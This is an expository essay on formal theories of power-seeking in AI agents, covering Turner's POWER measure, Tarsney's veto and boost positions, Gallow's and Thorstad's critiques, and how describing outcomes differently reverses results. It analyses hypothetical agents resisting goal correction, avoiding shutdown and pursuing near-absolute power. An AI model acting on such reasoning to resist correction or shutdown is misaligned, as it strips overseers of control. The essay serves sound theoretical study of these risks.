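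The same is true when people want to correct an AI system's goals. Everitt and colleagues warn that if designers specify the initial goal wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to change it. This assumes that the goal leaves out the designers' wishes. Suppose a system cares about both a task and complying with its designers, and they ask it to accept a corrected version of the task. If it refuses, it scores 0.9 on the original task and 0 on compliance. If it accepts, it scores 0.2 on the original task and 1 on compliance. Accepting serves its present goals better when compliance has more than about 41 percent of the weight.

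## Preventing the worst outcome against promoting the best

Many of the reversals so far come from giving extra weight to something in particular, such as the shutdown state or a bakery's bread. Tarsney describes two positions whose ranking reverses even when the weighting must treat every outcome alike.

There are n possible outcomes. In the veto position, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the others are then equally likely. In the boost position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/(n + 2), which leaves 1/(n + 2) for each of the others. With ten outcomes, the veto leaves nine with probability 1/9 each, while the boost gives one outcome probability 1/4 and the other nine 1/12 each. Neither position offers every lottery that the other does, so inclusion does not rank them.

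Suppose a goal gives value 1 to k of the ten outcomes and 0 to the rest. The agent will either rule out an outcome it rejects or boost one it accepts. For any k from 1 to 9,

score of the veto position = k/9

score of the boost position = (k + 2)/12

| Outcomes the goal accepts | Veto position | Boost position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
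| 9 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The first and last rows are Tarsney's two cases with n set to 10. The rows between them, the tie at k = 6, and the averages and thresholds below are further arithmetic on his example and don't appear in his paper.

Suppose some goals accept nine outcomes and the others accept only one. The veto position leads by 1/12 on the goals that accept nine and trails by 5/36 on those that accept one, so it is more powerful overall when the goals that accept nine have more than 5/8 of the weight. With n outcomes, the two positions tie on a goal that accepts 2(n − 1)/3 outcomes, which is nearly two thirds of them when n is large.

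### Why treating outcomes alike does not help

These weightings need not favour any outcome. Among agents that accept nine of the ten outcomes, each outcome can be equally likely to be the one they reject. Unlike the shutdown state, the veto and boost positions treat all outcomes alike, so swapping values between outcomes changes neither position's score. If a weighting favours the veto position, every permuted version does too.

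Changing how many outcomes satisfy a typical goal reverses the ranking. Tarsney explains that an "easy to please" agent finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible, so it mainly wants protection against the few bad ones. A "hard to please" agent finds most outcomes nearly as bad as possible and wants to make the few good ones more likely.

The comparison also works for goals that give outcomes values between 0 and 1. Let S be the sum of the ten values, M the highest and m the lowest. The veto position scores (S − m)/9 and the boost position scores (S + 2M)/12, so the boost position does better when

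S/10 < 0.6M + 0.4m

A goal favours the boost position if the average outcome is less than 60 percent of the way from the worst outcome to the best. Rescaling the goal's values doesn't change the result.

Under independent uniform goals, the average outcome is usually about halfway between the worst and the best. The boost position therefore has more power, about 0.568 compared with 0.545 for the veto position, and it is the better position for about 89 percent of goals. If we move weight from these goals to goals that accept nine outcomes, the veto position becomes more powerful once we have moved about 21 percent of the weight.

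### What the proof establishes

Tarsney's result concerns agents with randomly generated goals. He wants the distribution of goals to express ignorance about what an agent wants, so he imposes three conditions:

- Swapping utilities between outcomes does not change how likely a goal is.
- The distribution gives some probability to every region of possible goals, however small.
- Agents that value all outcomes equally have probability zero.

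Many distributions meet these conditions. For example, suppose 99 percent of agents give nine outcomes values between 0.99 and 1 and one outcome a value between 0 and 0.01, with each outcome equally likely to be the low one. The remaining 1 percent have independent uniform goals. At least 99 percent of all agents then choose the veto position. If the 99 percent instead give one outcome a high value and nine outcomes low values, at least 99 percent choose the boost position.

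Ranking the boost position first is therefore wrong about nearly every agent under the first distribution, and ranking the veto position first is wrong about nearly every agent under the second. Ranking them as equally powerful also fails, because agents are not equally likely to choose them under either distribution. Tarsney's Proposition 5 states more generally that no complete ranking of positions by power predicts the choices of randomly generated agents under every distribution that meets the conditions. "Predicts" here means only that an agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions.

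POWER gives a complete ranking for any chosen distribution and discount rate. Tarsney also considers the highest probability that the agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over every possible set. With ten outcomes, this average is about 0.583 for the boost position and 0.555 for the veto position. But the average also depends on a weighting of goals, since it counts equally each of the 1,024 sets of outcomes that a goal might accept. The average set contains five outcomes, fewer than the six at which the positions tie.

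Tarsney concludes that a measure of power derived purely from first principles will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. To do better, we need to know something about how the agents get their goals. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026), Turner makes the related argument that predicting bad outcomes from AI requires taking a stance on how AI systems will tend to select plans.

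### Whether ignorance favours hard-to-please goals

Gallow also models ignorance about an agent's desires, but his assumptions prevent this reversal. He assumes that all outcomes have the same expected value, that an outcome's value is as likely to be a given distance above that expected value as below it, and that the outcomes' values are independent.

Under these conditions, every goal is as likely as its mirror image, in which high and low values are swapped. For example, the mirror image of a goal satisfied by nine of the ten outcomes is satisfied by only one. If a goal's average outcome is more than 60 percent of the way from the worst to the best, its mirror image's average is less than 40 percent of the way. So whenever a goal favours the veto position, its mirror image favours the boost position by a larger margin. The boost position therefore has more power under all of Gallow's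 distributions when there are ten outcomes, or any other number above four.

The reversal disappears only when high and low values mirror each other. Independence alone does not remove it. If each outcome independently has a 90 percent chance of being acceptable, for example, the veto position has more power, at about 0.96 compared with 0.92.

Tarsney's three conditions leave open what proportion of agents are easy to please rather than hard to please, because he avoids assumptions that ignorance does not clearly justify. Giving mirror images equal weight would fix that proportion at one half. Someone who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to expect it to be easy rather than hard to please, which might seem to support equal weights, but they also don't know the proportion.

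Evidence about actual goals might help. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if it counts many possible futures as close to the best feasible one, and fussy if it counts few. They find it surprisingly hard to specify an easygoing view, and argue that most plausible views are fussy.

A fussy view may favour the veto position over the boost position if the worst outcome is terrible. Suppose a person values one outcome at 100, eight at 1 and the last at 0. The boost position scores about 26 and the veto position 12. If the last outcome is worth −1,000 instead, the boost position scores about −58, while the veto position still scores 12 because the veto rules that outcome out. She is just as fussy about what counts as a nearly ideal future, but she now needs above all to avoid a disaster. The two positions tie when the worst outcome is worth −164.

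### Stopping proposals and passing them

Voters face a similar choice between the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it, which Coleman (1968) distinguished in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*. A rule that makes proposals easier to block also makes them harder to pass.

Suppose the other four members of a five-member committee vote at random. Under majority rule, the fifth member gets her way 11 times in 16, whether she wants a proposal to pass or fail. If proposals need unanimity, she can stop every one she dislikes, but those she supports pass only 1 time in 16. Unanimity gives her more power than majority rule only when stopping proposals she dislikes has more than two thirds of the weight.

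The countries that founded the International Monetary Fund disagreed about this trade-off. According to Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, the United States had 33 percent of the votes and wanted major decisions to require four fifths, so that it could block them alone. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, preferred simple majorities. He wrote in 1943 that the four-fifths rule would limit the United States' power to make changes as much as it would increase its power to stop them.

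The American view prevailed, and the most important decisions now need 85 percent of the votes. Leech calculates that under this rule the five largest members have almost no power by any of his measures, except for the United States' total power to prevent action. He says the United States was failing to maximise its own power within the institution, but adds that it wanted a veto because it did not trust the new institutions. A country that expects most proposals to harm it has good reason to give more weight to stopping them.

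Unlike Tarsney's veto position, a committee veto protects one outcome, the status quo. A member who likes the status quo gains from the veto, while a member who wants any of several changes may lose. The committee's reversal therefore doesn't show that even-handed weightings can disagree, which is why Tarsney's more artificial pair of positions matters for the theory.

### Absolute power

According to Tarsney, no weighting of goals can rank any position above absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can also produce any lottery over outcomes by choosing at random, so it has every option that other positions offer.

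One person's power need not come at anyone else's expense. In Tarsney's example, some friends ordering a pizza all want the same toppings, but each would go along with any other combination that someone suggested, so every one of them has absolute power over the pizza.

Absolute power can tie with a lesser position. An agent that accepts nine of ten outcomes gets 1 from both absolute power and the veto position, because it only needs to rule out the tenth outcome. The boost position leaves every outcome possible, so any agent that prefers some outcomes to others strictly prefers absolute power to this position.

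Real agents are unlikely to have absolute power, but Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power will be nearly as attractive, because small changes in an agent's options make only small differences to its expected utility. Suppose an agent can give any one of the ten outcomes probability p, with the others sharing the rest equally. The boost position is the case where p is 1/4. For a goal that rejects j outcomes and accepts the rest, this kind of control scores higher than the veto position when p is greater than 1/j. That threshold is 1/9 for an agent that rejects nine outcomes and 1/2 for one that rejects two.

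An agent that rejects only one outcome does better with the veto whenever p is below 1, because nearly absolute power leaves that outcome some probability, so nearly absolute power never dominates the veto position. But giving up the veto lowers the agent's chance of an acceptable outcome by only (1 − p)/9, or about 0.001 when p is 0.99. The table shows how much weight must be on goals that accept nine outcomes for the veto position to have more power, if all the other goals accept only one.

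| Probability p the agent can give to any one outcome | Threshold weight on goals that accept nine |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62.5% |
| 0.50 | 87.5% |
| 0.90 | 98.6% |
| 0.99 | 99.9% |

The required p is lower if the agent cares about differences between the outcomes it finds acceptable. If it values the best outcome at 1, the worst at 0 and the other eight at 0.99, it prefers nearly absolute power to the veto when p is above about 0.93. If it values those eight at only 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.2.

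Thorstad observes that most people find the prospect of world domination unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail. This can be consistent with Tarsney's claim that no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer another position to absolute power, because ruling the world is not absolute power in Tarsney's sense if the ruler must give up outcomes she wants. Tarsney mentions that pursuing power can rule out a quiet, carefree, private life. Someone who wants such a life may do better without power over everyone else, even if that power would let her decide almost everything about their lives.

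An attempt to gain absolute power may also fail. Suppose an agent can give up the boost position to make the attempt, and failure leaves it with a score of 0. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 25 percent for an agent that accepts only one outcome, or above 92 percent for an agent that accepts nine. At a 50 percent chance of success, the attempt is better for goals that accept fewer than four outcomes and worse for goals that accept more than four. Tarsney expects his exception to be informative about AI agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It may be of little use for understanding agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people cannot hope to come close to absolute power and seeking more power is usually very risky.

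## Dividing one outcome into many

Describing the outcomes in more detail can also reverse which position is more powerful, even if every outcome's value is still drawn from the same uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

In the graph from Turner and colleagues, shutdown is a single state that averages 1/2 under independent uniform goals, while the right state offers two places to stay and averages 2/3. Suppose instead that the agent can keep, erase or publish its records just before it stops, and that we count these as three end states. If it has to shut down but can choose how, it gets the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. Shutdown now has a higher average than the right state.

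More generally, suppose there are k ways of shutting down and n places to stay. Each of the k + n outcomes is equally likely to be the best one for a given goal, so shutdown is better for k/(k + n) of the goals. When k exceeds n, shutdown is better for most goals and has the higher average. With three ways of shutting down and two places to stay, shutdown is better for 60 percent of the goals, compared with 33 percent when there was only one way.

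Dividing the outcome changes the weighting of goals but not what the agent can do. Half of the goals value shutdown at less than 1/2 when it is a single end state, but only one goal in eight values every kind of shutdown at less than 1/2 when there are three. The new description therefore gives more weight to goals that some form of shutdown serves well. Empowerment doesn't depend on goals, but it counts distinguishable states, so it rises from 0 bits to about 1.6 for the agent that must shut down, compared with 1 bit for the right state.

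### Choosing between the endings

The extra end states help only if the agent can choose among them. If chance decides what happens to the records, or the agent's operators decide without regard to its goals, the agent gets one of the three draws at random, which averages 1/2 however many end states there are. If the agent gets the end state it wants with probability c and otherwise a random one, it averages 1/2 + c/4. This exceeds 2/3 only when c is above 2/3.

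The goals must also assign different values to the endings. An agent that doesn't care about its records gets the same value from all three, and that value averages 1/2. If w is the weight on goals that assign the endings independent values, and the remaining weight is on goals that assign them all the same value, then shutdown has an average value of 1/2 + w/4. The threshold weight is therefore also 2/3.

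The reversal also depends on dividing only the shutdown outcome. An agent that continues running could also keep, erase or publish its records. If we divide each of its two places to stay in the same way, it has six outcomes to choose from and averages 6/7, so running has the higher average again. Dividing every outcome into the same number of versions never changes the order, and running stays better for two thirds of the goals. But both averages move closer to 1, so the gap between them shrinks and other changes can reverse the order more easily. The last column of the table shows how much weight would reverse the order if it went to a goal that gives every form of shutdown a value of 1 and everything else 0.

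| Versions of each outcome | Shutdown | Right state | Threshold weight on the shutdown goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.857 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.5% |

### The student's blog

In 2021, a commenter called ofer raised this problem in a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. The report refers readers to Alex Turner and colleagues for a formal definition of power, and Turner replied to the comment.

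They were discussing a student who can go straight to college or take a gap year first. ofer added that the student records everything she does in a blog that nobody reads. If each state's description includes the blog's text, two different courses of action can never lead to the same state.

Suppose, for example, that the student has two decisions left on either path, each between two actions, and is so patient that only her final situation matters. Her four possible sequences of actions lead to two different situations on the first path and four on the second, so her POWER is 2/3 on the first and 4/5 on the second. If the blog is part of the state, both paths have four end states and a POWER of 4/5. In general, if the agent always has the same number of actions and every sequence leads to a different state, all the states it could reach at a given time have equal POWER under independent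 uniform goals.

ofer concluded that POWER needs a well-chosen distribution of goals, because otherwise it depends on arbitrary decisions about what to include in a state. The tie does require strange goals. Under independent draws, the value of becoming a doctor with one blog text tells us nothing about the value of becoming a doctor with a slightly different text. If the student's goals ignore the blog, the second path leads by 4/5 to 2/3, as before. It also leads under any mixture of the two kinds of goal, as long as the goals that ignore the blog have some weight.

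### The chatbot's transcript

ofer's second example was a chatbot that works as a salesperson, with the whole text of the conversation as its state. The customer may close the browser window, but if the transcript includes whatever the chatbot writes afterwards, the chatbot can still produce just as many different transcripts. Its POWER under independent uniform goals is therefore constant, and losing the customer makes no difference.

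Turner saw nothing wrong with this result. If the chatbot's goals concern only the text, nothing that happens in the world can expand or reduce what it can write. If its goals concern the wider world, the states have to describe that world, and POWER changes accordingly.

But a sufficiently detailed description of the world may have the same effect as a blog or a transcript. ofer considered a model in which each state gives the location of every atom. If the world is deterministic and its laws are reversible, the agent's past actions can be worked out from those locations, so different sequences of actions lead to different states unless the actions have identical effects. ofer therefore argued that POWER under independent uniform goals stops matching the ordinary idea of power in complex, realistic worlds, although it may match well in simple ones.

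The argument requires the agent to have the same number of effective actions in every state, which is not true if the agent can be destroyed. For example, a student who dies can no longer write her blog. In a deterministic world, a working machine has more possible futures than a destroyed one, which has only one, even if we describe both down to the atom. ofer agreed that if an agent can lose its influence over the world, POWER will generally be higher in states where it keeps that influence.

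### Pac-Man with many ways to lose

Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as an example, keeping the game's rules but allowing any reward function in place of the usual score. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it and the game enters a "game over" state that shows the final configuration. If it goes another way, it can settle into any of thousands of other long-run patterns. A patient agent therefore avoids the ghost under most reward functions.

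Someone could object that "game over" might be 5 googolplex different states, where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Turner accepts that if the agent could choose among all those states and could value them differently, optimal policies would tend to make it die immediately.

The two ways of comparing positions respond differently when one outcome is divided into many. Suppose, in a smaller example, that a living player has 5,000 places to stay. With one "game over" state, dying is best for one goal in 5,001. If that state is divided into a million that the player can choose between, dying is best for 99.5 percent of goals. But POWER barely changes, because a living player already scores 0.9998 and no position can score above 1. Moving 0.02 percent of the weight to a goal that values only staying alive would make the living player more powerful again.

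In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner answers that the claim about 5 googolplex states is "both falsifiable and false". POWER is defined in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for what follows each action in each state. An agent's designers choose its inputs, such as images of the game screen, and its possible outputs. If what the agent sees next depends only on its current input and action, these choices and the rules of the game determine the whole model. An agent that sees the same screen after every death by the red ghost has one state for that ending, and a reward function defined on its states cannot distinguish 5 googolplex versions of it. We may not know how an agent encodes its inputs, but that doesn't justify assuming any encoding we like.

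Because the "game over" state shows the final configuration, there are many ways to lose. This favours staying alive, since a player that dies now gets only one of those endings and can no longer choose among others.

In the discussion with ofer, Turner also argued that people who insist on "really weird modelling choices" can get weird results from POWER, but their model no longer describes the original situation well. Turner claimed to have a proof that, across a large range of changes to the distribution of goals, certain obvious states have more POWER than others under most distributions. Turner advised treating modelling choices as one more consideration and checking that conclusions hold under the plausible ones. On this view, the examples do not show that POWER is a bad measure.

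### When several descriptions are reasonable

Agreement among most distributions only partly answers ofer's objection, because Turner and colleagues count permuted weightings over a fixed list of states. If that list has three shutdown endings that the agent can choose between and two states where it can stay running, their theorem for very patient agents favours shutdown. Dominance is more reliable here. However finely we divide the shutdown endings, a running agent that can enter any of them without delay still has at least as much POWER as one that must shut down.

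Turner's appeal to architecture works best for an agent that already exists. Before building one, a designer could give a Pac-Man agent the full screen, only the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, or the screen and a clock. These choices divide the endings differently, and each could be sensible. Another participant in the discussion said that the choice of architecture is itself the subjective decision. Practical needs limit that choice, because an agent with too few states will play badly and a model with too many is hard to use. More than one option may still remain.

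Turner agreed that there is no single correct architecture, and proposed considering each one that designers might use, along with the goals they would probably give it, to see what the theory predicts. Turner thought it plausible that the choice of architecture would make little difference in practice, but did not yet claim this. The choice would matter in the shutdown example if we were unsure whether a system's goals would distinguish the three endings. Shutdown would rank higher if the probability that they did was above 2/3.

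No engineer has specified a list of states for people and companies. The owners of a firm could close it by selling it to a rival, giving it to the staff or breaking it up. Owners who care what happens to the firm would count these as three outcomes, while owners who only want to be rid of it would count them as one. We therefore need some idea of which goals matter before we can decide how many outcomes to count.

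### Equal weight by length, area or volume

Philosophers of probability have long faced a similar problem. The principle of indifference gives equal probability to alternatives when we have no reason to favour any of them, but Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that the answer can depend on how we describe the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives an example adapted from Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. If we spread probability evenly over side lengths, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. But a cube with half-foot sides has faces of 1/4 square foot and a volume of 1/8 cubic foot, so spreading probability evenly over face areas gives 1/4, and spreading it evenly over volumes gives 1/8.

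| Probability spread evenly over | Chance that the side is at most half a foot | Average side in feet |
|---|---|---|
| Side length | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Face area | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Volume | 1/8 | 3/4 |

The averages are the same as those for shutdown with one, two and three endings because the distributions are the same. If we spread probability evenly over volumes, a cube's side is below x with probability x³, which is also the probability that the best of three draws is below x. Dividing shutdown into three endings therefore changes the distribution of its value in the same way that switching from lengths to volumes changes the distribution of side lengths.

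One proposed remedy is to give equal weight only to the most specific alternatives. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, objects that there may be no most specific alternatives, or several conflicting sets of them. For instance, any range of colours can be divided further, and weighting wavelengths equally contradicts weighting frequencies equally. For POWER, the most specific description might locate every atom, which led to ofer's ties. Turner's approach divides outcomes only by differences that the agent's inputs can register, so it avoids this difficulty when we know what those inputs are.

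The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to save the principle by requiring equal probabilities in any two problems where we have the same knowledge. Independent uniform goals meet this requirement if we swap the names of outcomes, but not if we divide an outcome. Choosing another distribution would not help if we still drew each outcome's value from it independently. Let F be the probability that an outcome's value is below some number. If we divide the outcome into three, the best of them is below that number with probability F³, which equals F only if F is 0 or 1. Division would have no effect only if every outcome had the same fixed value under every goal, and then all positions would be equally powerful.

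In physics, the right division is sometimes a matter of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that physicists can derive three statistical laws by dividing up the ways particles can occupy states differently and giving equal weight to the possibilities in each division. One law applies to photons, another to electrons and the third to no known particles. Nobody could have worked out which was which from the principle of indifference alone.

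## How often reversals occur in formal models

We can measure how often reversals occur by asking how many pairs of positions at least one weighting reverses, or by taking one pair and asking how many weightings reverse its usual ranking. The answers can differ widely, because the only weightings that reverse a pair may be ones that hardly anyone would choose.

### Pairs that some weighting can reverse

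Some weighting reverses a pair exactly when neither position dominates, so we need the probability of dominance. Suppose there are K goals, and on each goal A and B are equally likely to have the advantage. Suppose also that there are no ties and that an advantage on one goal reveals nothing about the others. A then does better on every goal with probability (1/2)ᴷ, and so does B, which gives

probability of dominance = 2 × (1/2)ᴷ = 2^(1 − K)

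One position dominates the other in half of all pairs when there are two goals, but in only 1 pair in 512 (about 0.2 percent) when there are ten.

A thousand positions form about 500,000 pairs. With 20 goals, we should expect one position to dominate the other in only about one pair, and with 30 goals probably in none. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026) proves a general version of this result for n points with independent, evenly distributed coordinates. Dominance almost disappears once the number of coordinates is well above 2 log₂ n, which is about 20 for a thousand points.

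In practice, an advantage on one goal usually predicts an advantage on others. A healthy person with savings, for example, is better placed than a sick person in debt for nearly any goal. Correlation measures the strength of this connection, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

Suppose A's advantage on each goal is the sum of a general part, shared by all goals, and a specific part, drawn independently for each goal. If both parts come from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the advantages are jointly normal and any two have a correlation of one half.

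A dominates if every special part is larger than minus the general part. Since the bell curve is symmetric, minus the general part is another draw from it. We therefore have K + 1 independent draws from one curve, and A dominates if minus the general part is the lowest, which has probability 1/(K + 1). B dominates if it is the highest, which is equally likely, so the probability that either position dominates is 2/(K + 1).

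| Number of goals | Dominance with independent advantages | Dominance with correlation one half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 2% |

With ten goals and a correlation of 0.9, one position dominates the other in about 61 percent of pairs. But if two positions divide the same budget differently between goals, and a dollar adds the same amount to any goal's score, neither can dominate, because the position that scores higher on one goal must score lower on another.

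Even with a correlation of one half, dominance becomes rare as the list of goals grows. The cases of dominance in earlier sections usually had a structural cause. For example, an ordinary bank balance dominates an account that its owner has to spend today, however many goals we list, because the owner of an ordinary balance can also spend it today.

### Matching each dissenting weighting with another

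A pair can be reversible whether the weights that reverse it are common or unusual. For positions A and B from the first section, the threshold weight was 0.6, so if we count all values of w equally, B is more powerful under 60 percent of weightings. With many goals there are many ways to count weightings. Turner and colleagues count the permuted versions of a weighting, and they call the set of all of these its orbit.

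The argument is easiest to follow for the left and right states of the eight-state world. On the right, the agent can stay in either of two places, while on the left it can stay in only one and visit the other.

1. Take any weighting under which the left state has more POWER than the right state.
2. Swap the values of the left and right states, and swap the values of their neighbours.
3. The right state now scores at least as much as the left state did before, because the agent can copy on the right anything it could do on the left. The left state scores at most as much as the right state did before, for the same reason. The right state therefore leads.
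4. Doing the swap again restores the original weighting, so two different weightings never turn into the same one. Each weighting that favours the left state thus has its own partner that favours the right state.

Therefore, at least as many weightings in the orbit favour the right state as favour the left. This is true whatever weighting we start with, including one that puts all the weight on a single goal.

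For example, suppose a patient agent's goal assigns 0.9 to the left state and 0.2 to its neighbour, and 0.5 to the right state and 0.8 to its neighbour. The left state leads by 0.9 to 0.8. After the swap, the right state scores 0.9 and the left state only 0.65, because the agent has to alternate between 0.5 and 0.8. Of the 24 ways to assign these four values to the four states, 16 favour the right state and 8 favour the left.

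In the special case of independent uniform goals, swapping outcomes doesn't change the goals' distribution, so the orbit contains only one weighting. The theorem implies that this weighting can't favour the left state.

### From one half to three quarters

When one position has several times as many options as another, the argument gives a larger majority. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified Pac-Man in which the player can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Suppose a goal assigns 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. Swapping death's value with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Each goal that favours death therefore has two partners that favour survival. Of the six permutations of these values, two favour death and four favour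 survival.

If each weighting in the minority can be matched with n weightings in the majority, with no overlap between matches, the majority is at least n times as large. In the eight-state world, the agent can stay in the shutdown state or in any of three other states. Turner and Tadepalli prove that avoiding shutdown is best for a patient agent under at least three quarters of the permutations of any reward function, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only half. When goals are drawn independently and uniformly, the share is about 76 percent, slightly above the bound because the agent can also alternate between states on the left. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that for the full game of Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make immediate death best.

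### What an equal count leaves out

Counting every permutation once weights them all equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others. In the three-outcome game, most of the weight falls on goals that favour death if each of the two dissenting permutations is more than twice as probable as each of the other four. In general, a majority of n to 1 cannot be reversed as long as no dissenting permutation is more than n times as probable as any permutation on the other side. A three-to-one majority therefore gives little protection against a designer trying to build a system that accepts shutdown, while a million-to-one majority gives much more.

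Turner and colleagues also point out that the majorities for separate comparisons need not consist of the same goals. For a patient agent with independent uniform goals, the left state is better than shutdown for 58 percent of goals, and the right state is better than the left for 60 percent. But only 29 percent of goals produce the full ranking, with right above left and left above shutdown.

The orbit argument also requires one position to contain a copy of what the other offers, and the veto and boost positions in Tarsney's example do not meet this condition. Every permutation of a given weighting makes the same position more powerful, but this is the veto position in one orbit and the boost position in another. Counting within orbits therefore can't settle which position is more powerful overall.

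### Why two fixed plans split goals evenly

Gallow proves a result that seems to contradict these majorities. If an agent's desires are random in his sense, each of two plans with different expected consequences is equally likely to be the better one, regardless of how risky the plans are or what they involve.

This happens because Gallow's assumptions make every goal as likely as its mirror image. If one plan beats another by some margin under a goal, it loses by the same margin under the mirror image, so each plan wins half the time and both have the same average value. Giving even a little extra weight to a goal that favours one plan therefore puts that plan ahead.

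The majorities appear when we compare sets of options. Suppose a patient agent can shut down or go right, where there are two places to stay. Shutting down is better than going right and staying in the first place under half of all goals, and the same is true of the second place. But an agent that goes right can pick whichever place it prefers, and shutting down is better than both under only a third of goals. Pairing each goal with its mirror image no longer gives an even split, because the mirror image turns the better of the two places into the worse one.

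Gallow and Turner's group are answering different questions. No single plan for staying switched on is more likely to beat shutdown than to lose to it, but most goals favour some such plan over shutdown. Gallow also proves that each of n plans with separate outcomes has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best. With three plans, that minimum is 25 percent, so none of them can be best for more than half of all goals.

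The even split disappears if the distribution of values is not symmetric. Suppose each outcome independently has a 90 percent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. One plan leads to a certain outcome, and another tosses a coin between two others. The certain plan is better under about 17 percent of goals, the coin toss is better under about 10 percent, and they tie under the rest. More goals therefore favor the certain plan, even though both plans have an average value of 0.9.

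### Trade school before college

Averages and counts can also give opposite results. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career. She can still attend college after trade school.

If the careers have independent uniform values, the best of the three available from trade school averages 3/4, and the best of the two available from college averages 2/3. Trade school is therefore the more powerful position. Yet for two thirds of goals, her best choice is to go straight to college, because her favourite career requires it and trade school would only delay her.

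These averages leave out any loss from the detour. Suppose the detour reduces the value of a college career by 10 percent. Being at trade school then averages about 0.70, which is still more than the 0.67 for college, but college is the better place to be under two thirds of goals.

| Her favourite career | Share of goals | Better place to be | Average lead under these goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trade | 1/3 | Trade school | 0.25 |
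| One of the two college careers | 2/3 | College | 0.07 |

As with shutdown, the average favours the position that leads under fewer goals but by a larger margin, while a count ignores the margin. Turner and colleagues compare the count to a median and POWER to a mean, and they include a network of states with the same figures in an appendix. College would become the more powerful position on average too if about 26 percent of the weight moved to a goal that values only one of the college careers, or if a detour removed more than about 18 percent of a college career's value.

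The case also rules out a simple theorem that agents always head for the most powerful states. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* credits Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy with finding the problem in an earlier interpretation of the results, and acknowledges that some powerful states are too far out of an agent's way. A student who hasn't started can already reach all three careers, so going to trade school doesn't add any careers to that set.

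The two measures agree more reliably at a fork, where each path leads to a separate region and the agent can't turn back. If one region contains a copy of the other's long-run options, Turner and colleagues show that a very patient agent tends to have more POWER there and tends to do best by going there. "Tends to" means that each claim holds under at least half of the permuted weightings that distinguish the two regions.

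### What the theorems imply about real agents

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but makes three objections to using it as evidence that AI systems will seek power over people.

The first is that the theorems concern whether an agent would avoid being shut down, while the argument for catastrophe depends on agents seeking so much power that humanity permanently loses control. An agent can have power, in the sense of being able to achieve its goals, even if its goal is benign, such as saving the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

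In Thorstad's next objection, designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of what the agent could do in either of the other regions, so by the same theorem most permutations favour entering Dreamland. If we accept this conclusion, the designers have an easy way to make the agent safe. We could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland's states, but then we can no longer infer much from ordinary shutdown being a single state.

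Dreamland divides shutdown into many endings, and the second reply still seems right, since few goals that people worry about would depend on which sheep an agent counts. But accepting it means we have to know something about the agent's goals before we count. If those goals distinguish many outcomes in the outside world and few inside Dreamland, a majority again favors staying out.

The remaining objection is that we learn little about what an agent will do by permuting its values. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Robbery has the higher value in one of the two permutations. If he could also blackmail or murder her, a crime would have the highest value in three quarters of the permutations. Yet having more crimes to choose from makes him no more likely to commit one, because the values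 he got from his upbringing were not drawn at random from the permutations.

Turner and Tadepalli provide a partial defence, because some of their permutations are settings that a developer could really choose. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets, and the first room contains only a key. Suppose an agent gets a positive reward for each kind of item it holds at the end. If it maximises reward perfectly, at least three quarters of the permutations of the four rewards lead it to leave the first room. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never manages to pick up the key, so no choice of these rewards gets it out of the room. Turner and Tadepalli call a training method retargetable if changing its settings can redirect its results in this way, and they expect better methods to be more retargetable.

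This connects the permutations to how developers train agents, but developers don't choose settings at random. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that a trained agent will not necessarily adopt its reward function as its goal. Turner and colleagues say that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under the conditions of their theorems, but only without other information. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though this may be hard.

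The dispute therefore depends on how strongly training selects among the permutations, and it can select very strongly. For example, a program that has learned to add ten-digit numbers gives the one correct answer out of billions of possible ones, and the number of wrong answers is no reason to expect a mistake.

But training can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour in every situation it covers. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such errors to become rarer as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments. Counting permutations is most informative about the goals that training hasn't distinguished. Even then, it is only a guide, because training may still make some of those goals more likely than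 others.

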